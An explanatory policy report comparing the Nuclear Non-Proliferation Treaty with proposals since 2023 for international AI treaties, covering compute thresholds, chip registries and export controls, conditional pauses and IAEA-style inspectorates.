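# Proposals for an AI nonproliferation treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their critics

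## What did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty trade, and what would an AI version copy?

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to get them. In return, these states received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force in 1970, and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

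Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaigners have proposed treaties for advanced AI that borrow from the NPT. Some would copy its structure closely, while others borrow little more than its language. Which parts are worth copying depends on what the NPT's parties exchanged and how much of what happened afterward was due to the treaty.

### The terms of the exchange

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles, which are based on a division of the parties into nuclear-weapon states and all others. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026) lists the five countries that meet the definition: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.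 Testing a device after that date does not make a country a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The parties could amend the date, but only with the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, so each of the five can veto any addition to their class.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any other state to make them. Under Article II, all the other parties promise not to accept nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. This second promise is forbearance, a state's promise not to build something it could build or might want. Neither article stops the five from enlarging their own arsenals.

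A state could easily break such a promise in secret, because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Article III therefore requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections that show whether anyone is diverting a civilian programme to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, carries out the inspections. Its safeguards cover all fissionable material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The article places no comparable obligation on the five nuclear-weapon states. It also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

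In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got Article IV, which confirms an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how, with particular regard to developing countries. The right is broad enough to cover national enrichment plants, which can bring a state close to a weapon without breaking any rules. Negotiators in the 1960s also thought that nuclear explosions might have civilian uses, and Article V, now mostly forgotten, promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits at a low charge. Because Articles I and II forbade giving them the explosives, these states could only have the explosions carried out for them as a service.

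Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Its purpose is clear from an earlier US government document, the Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, which considered it unlikely that other countries would abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely while the two superpowers continued their arms race.

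Article X lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The notice must state the "extraordinary events" that have put the party's supreme interests at risk, and the party itself judges whether the events qualify. The same article gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, which the parties made indefinite in 1995. Iran has spent much of 2026 weighing withdrawal. After Israel and the United States began strikes on the country in February, a spokesman for its parliament's national security commission complained that membership "has had no benefit for us", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. Members of parliament were still debating an exit in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

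The treaty's obligations are uneven. The non-nuclear-weapon states accepted specific duties that inspectors can check, while the nuclear-weapon states agreed only to negotiate on disarmament. That so many governments signed anyway suggests they also wanted assurance about their neighbours. A country that gives up the bomb is much safer if its neighbours do the same, and inspections let each country show the others that it has.

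### Inspectors, suppliers and great powers

The treaty did little in its early years. Carl Robichaud, a longtime funder of nuclear security work, compared it in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China at first declined to join, as did several states with active weapons programmes, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Over the next three decades, governments strengthened the treaty, mostly by adding other measures around it.

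Inspection is the most visible of these. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how it works. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, compare the plant's layout with the design on file and leave surveillance equipment behind. Secret sites are harder to find, and the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the spies and satellites it lacks. It then investigates the suspect location.

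The original inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more data and quicker access. It applies only in states that accept it, and 140 had done so by 2023. Baker found no known major failure under the stricter system. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a small number of known attempts to cheat and would not include a violation that stayed completely hidden.

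Supplier controls grew out of India's 1974 explosion of what it described as a peaceful nuclear device. That year, exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. These controls work because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only a few kinds of plant can produce either. An economist would call the equipment for such plants an excludable input, a necessary ingredient that suppliers can withhold. The controls made a weapons programme slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but they did not stop all illicit trade. Abdul Qadeer Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, ran a sophisticated smuggling network in spite of them.

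The great powers also pressed other states not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States renewed its security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. States outside these arrangements faced UN sanctions, which the Security Council authorised against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and sometimes force, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

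The treaty works best when the great powers agree, and they no longer agree on Iran. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and China and Russia were opposed. The think tank FDD, which reported the result in *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), did not expect either country to support new penalties. The IAEA can find and report a violation, but it cannot itself force a state to stop.

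### The record

In the early 1960s most informed people expected nuclear weapons to spread widely. At a news conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and "15 or 20 or 25" in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). His warning drew on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

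Four of McNamara's eight countries eventually built nuclear weapons, though one of them, South Africa, dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. The treaty recognizes five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left.

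The NPT probably does not deserve credit for the whole gap between forecast and outcome. Many forecasters assumed that a country able to build the bomb would build it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. That assumption was a poor guide to what Sweden or Japan would want, with or without a treaty, and measuring the NPT against an inflated forecast overstates its effect.

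The years after 1974 are better evidence. In 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to go nuclear. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired weapons after that, while supplier controls, inspections and alliance guarantees all tightened. The timing doesn't prove that the treaty made the difference, because nobody can rerun the period without it. Robichaud suggests in Asterisk that a worldwide norm against acquiring the bomb may matter more than any of these measures. The treaty helped establish that norm, which left most governments seeing little use in having nuclear weapons.

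The nonproliferation regime has weakened. The treaty's eleventh Review Conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did the previous two. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the deadlock largely to a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept.

### What there is to control in AI

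An AI model of the kind these proposals concern consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. To train the model, a computer runs data through it, measures how far the output is from what the developer wanted, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, though better methods can get the same result with less. Several proposals therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. For example, Baker describes how a few leading countries could agree to require advance approval from an independent safety auditor for any training run above a high threshold.

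The arithmetic happens on AI chips, specialised processors that developers install by the thousand in data centres to train and run models. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is called an open-weight model, and its developer has no practical way to take the weights back.

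Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from month to month. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A treaty against it would ban something that does not exist yet.

People who find the nuclear comparison useful usually liken chips to enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects that inspectors could count and large clusters of them are hard to hide. Robichaud considered computing power the most likely choke point for AI, and Baker based a whole verification scheme on chips. The comparison weakens once a model is trained, because the model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost, while every bomb needs new fissile material.

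### Four features to compare

Four features of the NPT are enough to judge how closely an AI proposal follows it: the division of states into two classes, pledges of restraint, promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and inspection. A proposal can adopt any of these without the others.

A tiered treaty, such as the NPT, gives different classes of states different rights and duties. The alternative is a universal prohibition, which binds every party equally, including the most advanced. Drafters of a tiered AI treaty would have to decide where to draw the line between classes, which is harder than it was in 1968. A nuclear explosion is a definite event with a date, and only five countries had caused one by 1967. AI has no equivalent event, so drafters would need another criterion, such as the chips a country owns, the largest model its companies have trained, or some test of capability.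 Each criterion would produce a different list of countries.

How much a state gives up by renouncing a technology depends on whether it could have built it. Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons was a significant concession because Sweden was capable of building them. A country with few AI chips gives up little today by promising not to train frontier models, but the same promise may require it to give up much more in ten years. Governments in 1968 also knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what nuclear weapons could do, whereas governments renouncing the most dangerous AI would have to rely on forecasts.

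Promised access is the counterpart of Article IV. Benefit-sharing, meaning access, money or technical help for states that accept limits, could consist of chips, model weights or only permission to use a model that runs in another country. A state with its own chips can train its own models, while a state that only has an account with a foreign company is closer to the arrangement in Article V, under which states would receive the benefits of nuclear explosions without holding the devices.

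An AI treaty would need to settle who must admit inspectors and what the inspectors look for. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to admit them, and the IAEA's staff can do their job because experts agree on which materials and plants matter. Robichaud pointed out in Asterisk that there was no such agreement about which AI activities are unsafe. An inspector could confirm that a data centre holds the declared number of chips and still not know whether the treaty allowed the model being trained there.

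## Which proposals since 2023 copy the treaty, and how closely?

People who call for "an NPT for AI" want different things, and none of their proposals copies the whole treaty. Some want the countries that make AI chips to sell them only to states that accept safety rules. This comes closest to the bargain of 1968, because it offers states something valuable in return for restraint. Others want a ban on superintelligence that binds every country equally, and they take little from the NPT except the language of nonproliferation. Several heads of AI companies want an inspectorate like the IAEA but do not ask any country to renounce anything.

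### The proposals in order of date

In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Later that year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a compute threshold of 10²¹ FLOP that members would review every year, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

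The proposals of 2024 focused more on access. Klein and Patrick considered supplying AI to poorer countries with conditions attached. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" as a plan under which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and withhold key inputs from everyone else. Haydn Belfield, in a paper written in 2024 and posted in 2025, would stop states without certified safety rules from importing advanced chips. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu et al., 2024) gives the name "NPT+" to a regime that limits the spread of advanced AI and adds rules about its use.

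In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Scholefield and colleagues designed a treaty that would pause development only under certain conditions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, drafted an agreement against superintelligence for a coalition led by the United States and China.

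In a September 2026 TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot". Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also called for a ban in the magazine Persuasion. These are opinion articles rather than treaty texts, so the table lists only the 2023 draft. OpenAI's executives also returned to the idea of an international body in 2026.

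| Proposal | Kind | Classes of states | Restraint | Access | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | Inspectorate | None | Safety rules above a capability threshold | No promise | Audits and inspections |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Ban | None | No training above a compute threshold | AI below the threshold stays legal | New international monitoring body |
| Klein and Patrick, 2024 | Supplier terms | Suppliers and recipients | Recipients only | Models, computing power and money | Weaker than for nuclear material |
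| O'Keefe, 2024 | Supplier agreement | Members and outsiders | Members regulate frontier AI | Broad sharing of benefits | Mainly national regulators |
| Belfield, 2024 | Supplier agreement | Certified and uncertified states | Certified safety rules | Advanced chips | International agency |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Tiered regime | States with and without advanced AI | Limited spread, rules on use | Benefit-sharing | Less intrusive monitoring |
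| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Deterrence | Rival powers and rogue actors | Threat of sabotage, not a pledge | No promise | No treaty inspectors |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Conditional ban | None | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | Suggested, but not a provision | National safety institutes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Ban | None in principle | No training above a compute threshold | Mentioned, without terms | Chip registry and audits |
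| MIRI, 2025 | Ban | None in principle | No work towards superintelligence | Current uses continue | Chip tracking |
| OpenAI's executives, 2026 | Inspectorate | US leads, China a member | Common standards, slowdown when needed | Technology for those who follow the rules | Expert analysis of risks |

The NPT divides its own members into two classes, while O'Keefe and Belfield separate members from outsiders. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) also separate members from outsiders. They proposed an international organisation that would certify each state's AI rules, and certified states would restrict their trade in AI products with the rest. These plans resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than the NPT. NPT+ is closer to the treaty's design. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that, for powerful technologies with military uses, nonproliferation combined with rules on use was the only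 multilateral option with a strong historical precedent.

### Access on conditions

Klein and Patrick drew on the NPT for only one task, getting AI to poorer countries. They did not want an NPT for AI. They expected many overlapping institutions to govern AI and thought treaties would be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term.

Klein and Patrick compared two ways of giving countries AI support. The first follows Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries obtain vaccines, and would let each government decide what kind of support it needs. The second follows Article IV of the NPT. A country would receive models, computing power or money only if it met safety standards and refrained from certain kinds of AI development and use. They expected the outcome to fall between the two, because donors worry about the misuse of AI but not of vaccines.

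They also expected the conditions to be weaker than those on nuclear technology, because nuclear energy has a clearer link to a catastrophic weapon than AI does. Suppliers of nuclear technology also had more leverage. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb, so a country that wanted a reactor had no other supplier. A country that dislikes Western conditions on AI might turn to China, which offers infrastructure finance without political conditions.

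The nuclear history is more complicated than this account, since suppliers adopted common controls only after 1974. But the worry about China has grown since Klein and Patrick wrote. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading proprietary systems (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A government can download such a model without accepting anyone's conditions.

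### The pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues went furthest in adapting nuclear controls to chips. Under their plan, an international body sets a compute threshold, and no one may train a model above it during a pause. Experts regularly revise the threshold, lowering it if a new model matches the best earlier ones with less compute.

Chipmakers would report how many advanced chips they produce and where they send them. Each chip would carry an identifier so that a central registry could track its owners. Governments would cap production and license exports, limiting how many chips each buyer may have. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would check the identity and purpose of their largest customers.

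The "button" is a licence for the chip itself. Each chip comes with a fixed budget of operations, and once it has used them up, it slows down or stops until its owner gets a new licence. The authority normally renews licences automatically, but during a pause it refuses. It could therefore halt a training run by withholding licences, and the IAEA has no comparable power.

The technology is not ready. A version that relies on firmware, the software built into a chip, could be developed within a year, but a well-funded opponent might tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years of research. Developers could also split a large training run into many small ones, each within the limit.

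The plan mostly copies the NPT's restraints and inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues see the treaty as evidence that states will accept limits on dangerous capabilities in exchange for safe access to useful ones, but all their mechanisms restrict or monitor chips, and none delivers benefits. The rule would also apply unequally in practice. The chip-producing countries would divide up the production quotas, and regulators would classify buyers by how much they trust them. A country without chip factories would depend on other governments' opinion of it, much as it would under a tiered treaty.

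### A pause that depends on test results

The conditional treaty would let companies keep developing AI until tests showed that a model was too dangerous. Two of its three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that first proposed the idea in TIME in 2024.

The treaty covers a model once its training compute passes a threshold, which AI safety institutes set and revise. These institutes are government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a figure, which leaves a serious disagreement unresolved. The thresholds in the proposals they reviewed range from Miotti and Wasil's 10²¹ FLOP to the 10²⁵ FLOP favoured by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold difference.

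The institutes or other public bodies test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with some access to its inner workings as well as its answers. They consider whether humans could lose control of it, whether it could malfunction in other ways and whether someone could use it maliciously. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the governments in the treaty must make sure that development stops. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too. Unlike several other proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory. Its authors think it could work only with both the United States and China as members.

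The text is unclear about what happens when the institutes are unsure of a model's risk. One sentence requires them to be convinced that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The next calls for a pause if they determine that it does. Many models could meet neither condition, because the tests are immature. Britain's institute has said that the tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

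Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the institutes, which belong to national governments, may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. Other countries would have to accept the results. In practice, an American institute would probably clear American models and a Chinese body would clear Chinese ones. The NPT avoids this by sending inspectors who do not work for the government they are inspecting. Scholefield and colleagues do suggest that an international institution could carry out on-site inspections, but the institutes would still judge the risk.

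### An IAEA without an NPT

The IAEA was already eleven years old when the NPT opened for signature and expanded its role. An advocate can therefore call for an AI version of the IAEA without calling for an AI version of the NPT, and most of the industry's calls have done this.

In the 2023 version, any company or government whose AI passed a capability threshold would answer to an international authority, which could audit and inspect it, enforce safety standards and restrict the release of its models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres quickly endorsed the idea. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as a guide. None of this would have required a country to forgo advanced AI or entitled it to anything for joining.

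Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, described a fuller bargain in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*. Regulators would control where chips go and license the data centres that train models, and countries that joined would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful use. In the same article, Carl Robichaud doubted that this incentive would work as well for AI as it does for nuclear technology. He said most states like the IAEA because it helps them with things such as radiotherapy and power plants, whereas the market might spread AI without an agency's help. This is a serious problem for any such bargain, because if companies will sell AI to anyone, a treaty has to restrict access before it can offer access as a reward.

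OpenAI revived the idea on 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. Its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. Lehane said the body could resemble the IAEA, and that governments might build it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with safety institutes abroad, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). White House officials had indicated that they would reject global governance of AI.

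OpenAI set out its position in June in *Built for broad benefit*, which calls for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. Anthropic had already said that an option to slow or pause would be wise. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said that year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone.

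In a July Financial Times article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and, as an incentive, make "the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). This resembles a supplier agreement, except that it would supply access to AI instead of chips. It lacks the NPT's central element, a pledge of restraint.

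### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and reviewed 43 of them. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, others military strategy, international institutions or domestic safety rules. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of these also stress its limits, including its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the dominance of private companies and the lack of any agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

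The review's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence from it, learn from failed policies, and cite the bold plans of the 1940s to get bold plans considered now. This is a reasonable argument for studying nuclear history, but it gives little support for copying the treaty. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, which probably excluded some of the comparison's critics.

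The failed policies in the review include the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz summarises, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. China could easily see a US-led forum that rewards obedience with American technology as another attempt to lock in American dominance.

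## How would access to chips be traded for safety rules?

The two proposals that come closest to the NPT's bargain depend on the chip trade. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and a few allied countries control nearly all of their production. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that these countries sell the chips only to states with approved rules for frontier AI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, includes a similar condition in a wider agreement that would also share AI's benefits.

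### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield models his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that failed to meet safeguards written by a new International AI Agency, which would also help monitor compliance.

A state would qualify for access to chips mainly by regulating AI at home. Belfield describes rules for companies whose training runs exceed a compute threshold, and he treats 10²⁶ FLOP as the figure governments were converging on in 2024. A company planning such a run would notify the government and submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need permission to start. It would also have to protect the model's weights from theft, report how its largest data centres were being used and let independent testers examine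 the model. The agency would harmonise these national rules and eventually send inspectors to data centres. Belfield expects inspections to take a long time to begin, since the IAEA agreed its template for inspection agreements only thirteen years after its founding.

Certifying a state would achieve little if buyers there could pass the chips on to someone else, so Belfield puts chip tracking first. The first three of his plan's four stages only strengthen the export controls that the United States and its allies already have. Access depends on safety rules only in the fourth, so governments could build the entire tracking system for their own security reasons and never add the safety condition.

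The tracking begins with a chip registry like the one that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed, in which companies report every transfer of a chip from the factory until its destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that many chips reach their users through server builders, a few big distributors and numerous small resellers around the world. A six-company registry would not track these chips much beyond the first sale.

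The second stage adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is held responsible, which gives every company in the chain a reason to check its customers. Auditors also visit suppliers and data centres at random. Belfield argues that they need not check every chip, because a frontier training run would require diverting a great many. Random checks work best when a large share of a site's chips is missing. If a tenth of the registered chips were missing, an auditor who asked to see 50 at random would have a better than 99 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip, but the chance would fall to about 40 percent if only one in a hundred were missing.

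Auditors must also be able to recognise fake servers. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the smugglers allegedly put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to replace real ones already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run. They also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chips were in another country.

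In the third stage, members would require security features on the chips themselves. One such feature checks a chip's location by having a server send it a coded message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a genuine reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect a theft in transit. An owner might also distort the timings by rerouting traffic or taking control of a server.

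Another feature limits how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can combine them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Members could sell these limited chips to states they would not trust with ordinary ones. Belfield also considers remote enforcement, which resembles the renewable chip licence behind the "pause button". The think tank CNAS (2024) had proposed an early version, in which each chip would have an operating licence tied to the terms of its export licence.

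Remote enforcement would greatly increase what a state loses by breaking the rules. Under the basic agreement, members would stop selling it chips and could resume sales if they judged that it was complying again. The chips it already had would keep working, so it would fall behind only gradually. With remote enforcement, members could also switch off those chips. Belfield leaves the decision to restore access to the participating states and sets out no appeal procedure.

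### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, named his plan after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the creation of the IAEA. Members would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and stop non-members from undermining those two commitments.

Each commitment makes the others easier to keep. Safety rules are a burden, and a government may be tempted to relax them to attract AI companies. Benefit-sharing compensates states for that burden and for helping to enforce the export limits. The export limits make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving to a country that has none. Sharing powerful AI is also less dangerous when the recipients have accepted limits on its use. O'Keefe warns that the package could fail if a state collected chips or model weights as its share of the benefits and then left the agreement.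 He wants benefits that are generous but of little use to a state that has broken the agreement, and he admits that nobody has yet designed them.

The safety rules would cover only models with specific dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers or regulators would test frontier models for these capabilities. Each member could regulate all other models as it liked.

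O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Members would instead negotiate common standards through a central organisation, write them into national law and have national regulators enforce them. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections or evaluations. Members would also review one another, as happens in the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. O'Keefe expects the most influential members to use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to find and correct lapses.

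A state that still failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier AI hardware and software. This penalty is harsher than the one in the basic version of Belfield's proposal, because O'Keefe's controls could also cover cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. An expelled state could lose its rented computing power at once. But expulsion would also end inspections and peer review in the state that other members had the most reason to watch.

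Expulsion would work much better against buyers than against suppliers. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC. Expelling either country would damage the remaining members' own supply of chips. Expelling the United States, where the leading frontier developers have their headquarters, would leave little of the agreement. O'Keefe acknowledges that his plan works best if members regulate their own industries in good faith. He also expects governments to be tempted to go easy on their national champions, and thinks they would find it even harder to regulate frontier systems they were developing themselves.

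### Why chips give suppliers leverage

Belfield argues that advanced chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. Each dual-use good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The companies at these steps are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement needs only a few governments to participate actively.

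More recent figures support the general claim, though not for every step. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of supply-chain chokepoints, a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, and TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. Three firms share the market for high-bandwidth memory. Other steps are less concentrated, with five firms holding 90 percent of the silicon wafer market and five holding 70 percent of the overall market for chipmaking equipment.

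How the firms depend on one another matters more than how many there are. Makers of the same nuclear component are alternatives, so a buyer refused by one can try another, and a control fails if a single capable supplier ignores it. An advanced chip has to pass through a sequence of steps, so one country that controls an essential step can block production even if the others want to sell. This is an advantage over nuclear controls, but it applies only to new chips, because anyone who owns a finished chip can resell it. Relying on control of essential steps would also make the agreement depend heavily on the United States, because controls that rest on American pressure would weaken for everyone if Washington changed its policy.

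Belfield considers chips hard to stockpile, because each generation soon overtakes the last and a company that wants to compete at the frontier must keep buying. Suppliers can therefore renew their conditions with every order, whereas a state that has obtained enough enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't need to return for more. However, an old chip works as well as it did when it was new, so ageing is much less of a problem for a state that only wants to reach a particular dangerous capability than for one that wants the best AI in the world. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and he concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that.

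The controls would affect very few products. Belfield and his colleagues estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and less than about one in 400,000 chips overall. Members could therefore restrict them without interfering with the trade in phones, cars and ordinary computers.

### A Gulf state that wants a data centre

Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that lacked effective rules for frontier AI. Neither has a dedicated AI law, according to CMS's legal guides *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* and *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Suppose such a Gulf state wants a five-gigawatt data centre. An Emirati campus of that size is planned, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company announcement. Belfield thinks the largest training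 run of 2030 might need roughly that much electricity, along with computing power equal to tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a state could not at first import the chips it needed, though it could still buy small quantities or less advanced models. To qualify, it would have to pass a frontier AI law, set up a regulator, register its chips and accept monitoring by the international agency. It could then begin importing chips, each of which would be registered and subject to random audit. The state might even welcome security features on the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that many buyers in countries that exporters distrust would like a way to prove they are keeping to their licence conditions.

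Suppose the state later let a company carry out a large training run without the required risk assessment. The exporters would refuse to ship more chips. If the data centre were only half full, the state would have a strong reason to enforce its law again. If the data centre were already full, losing shipments would matter less until the state wanted the next generation of chips, unless the exporters could switch off the chips it already had.

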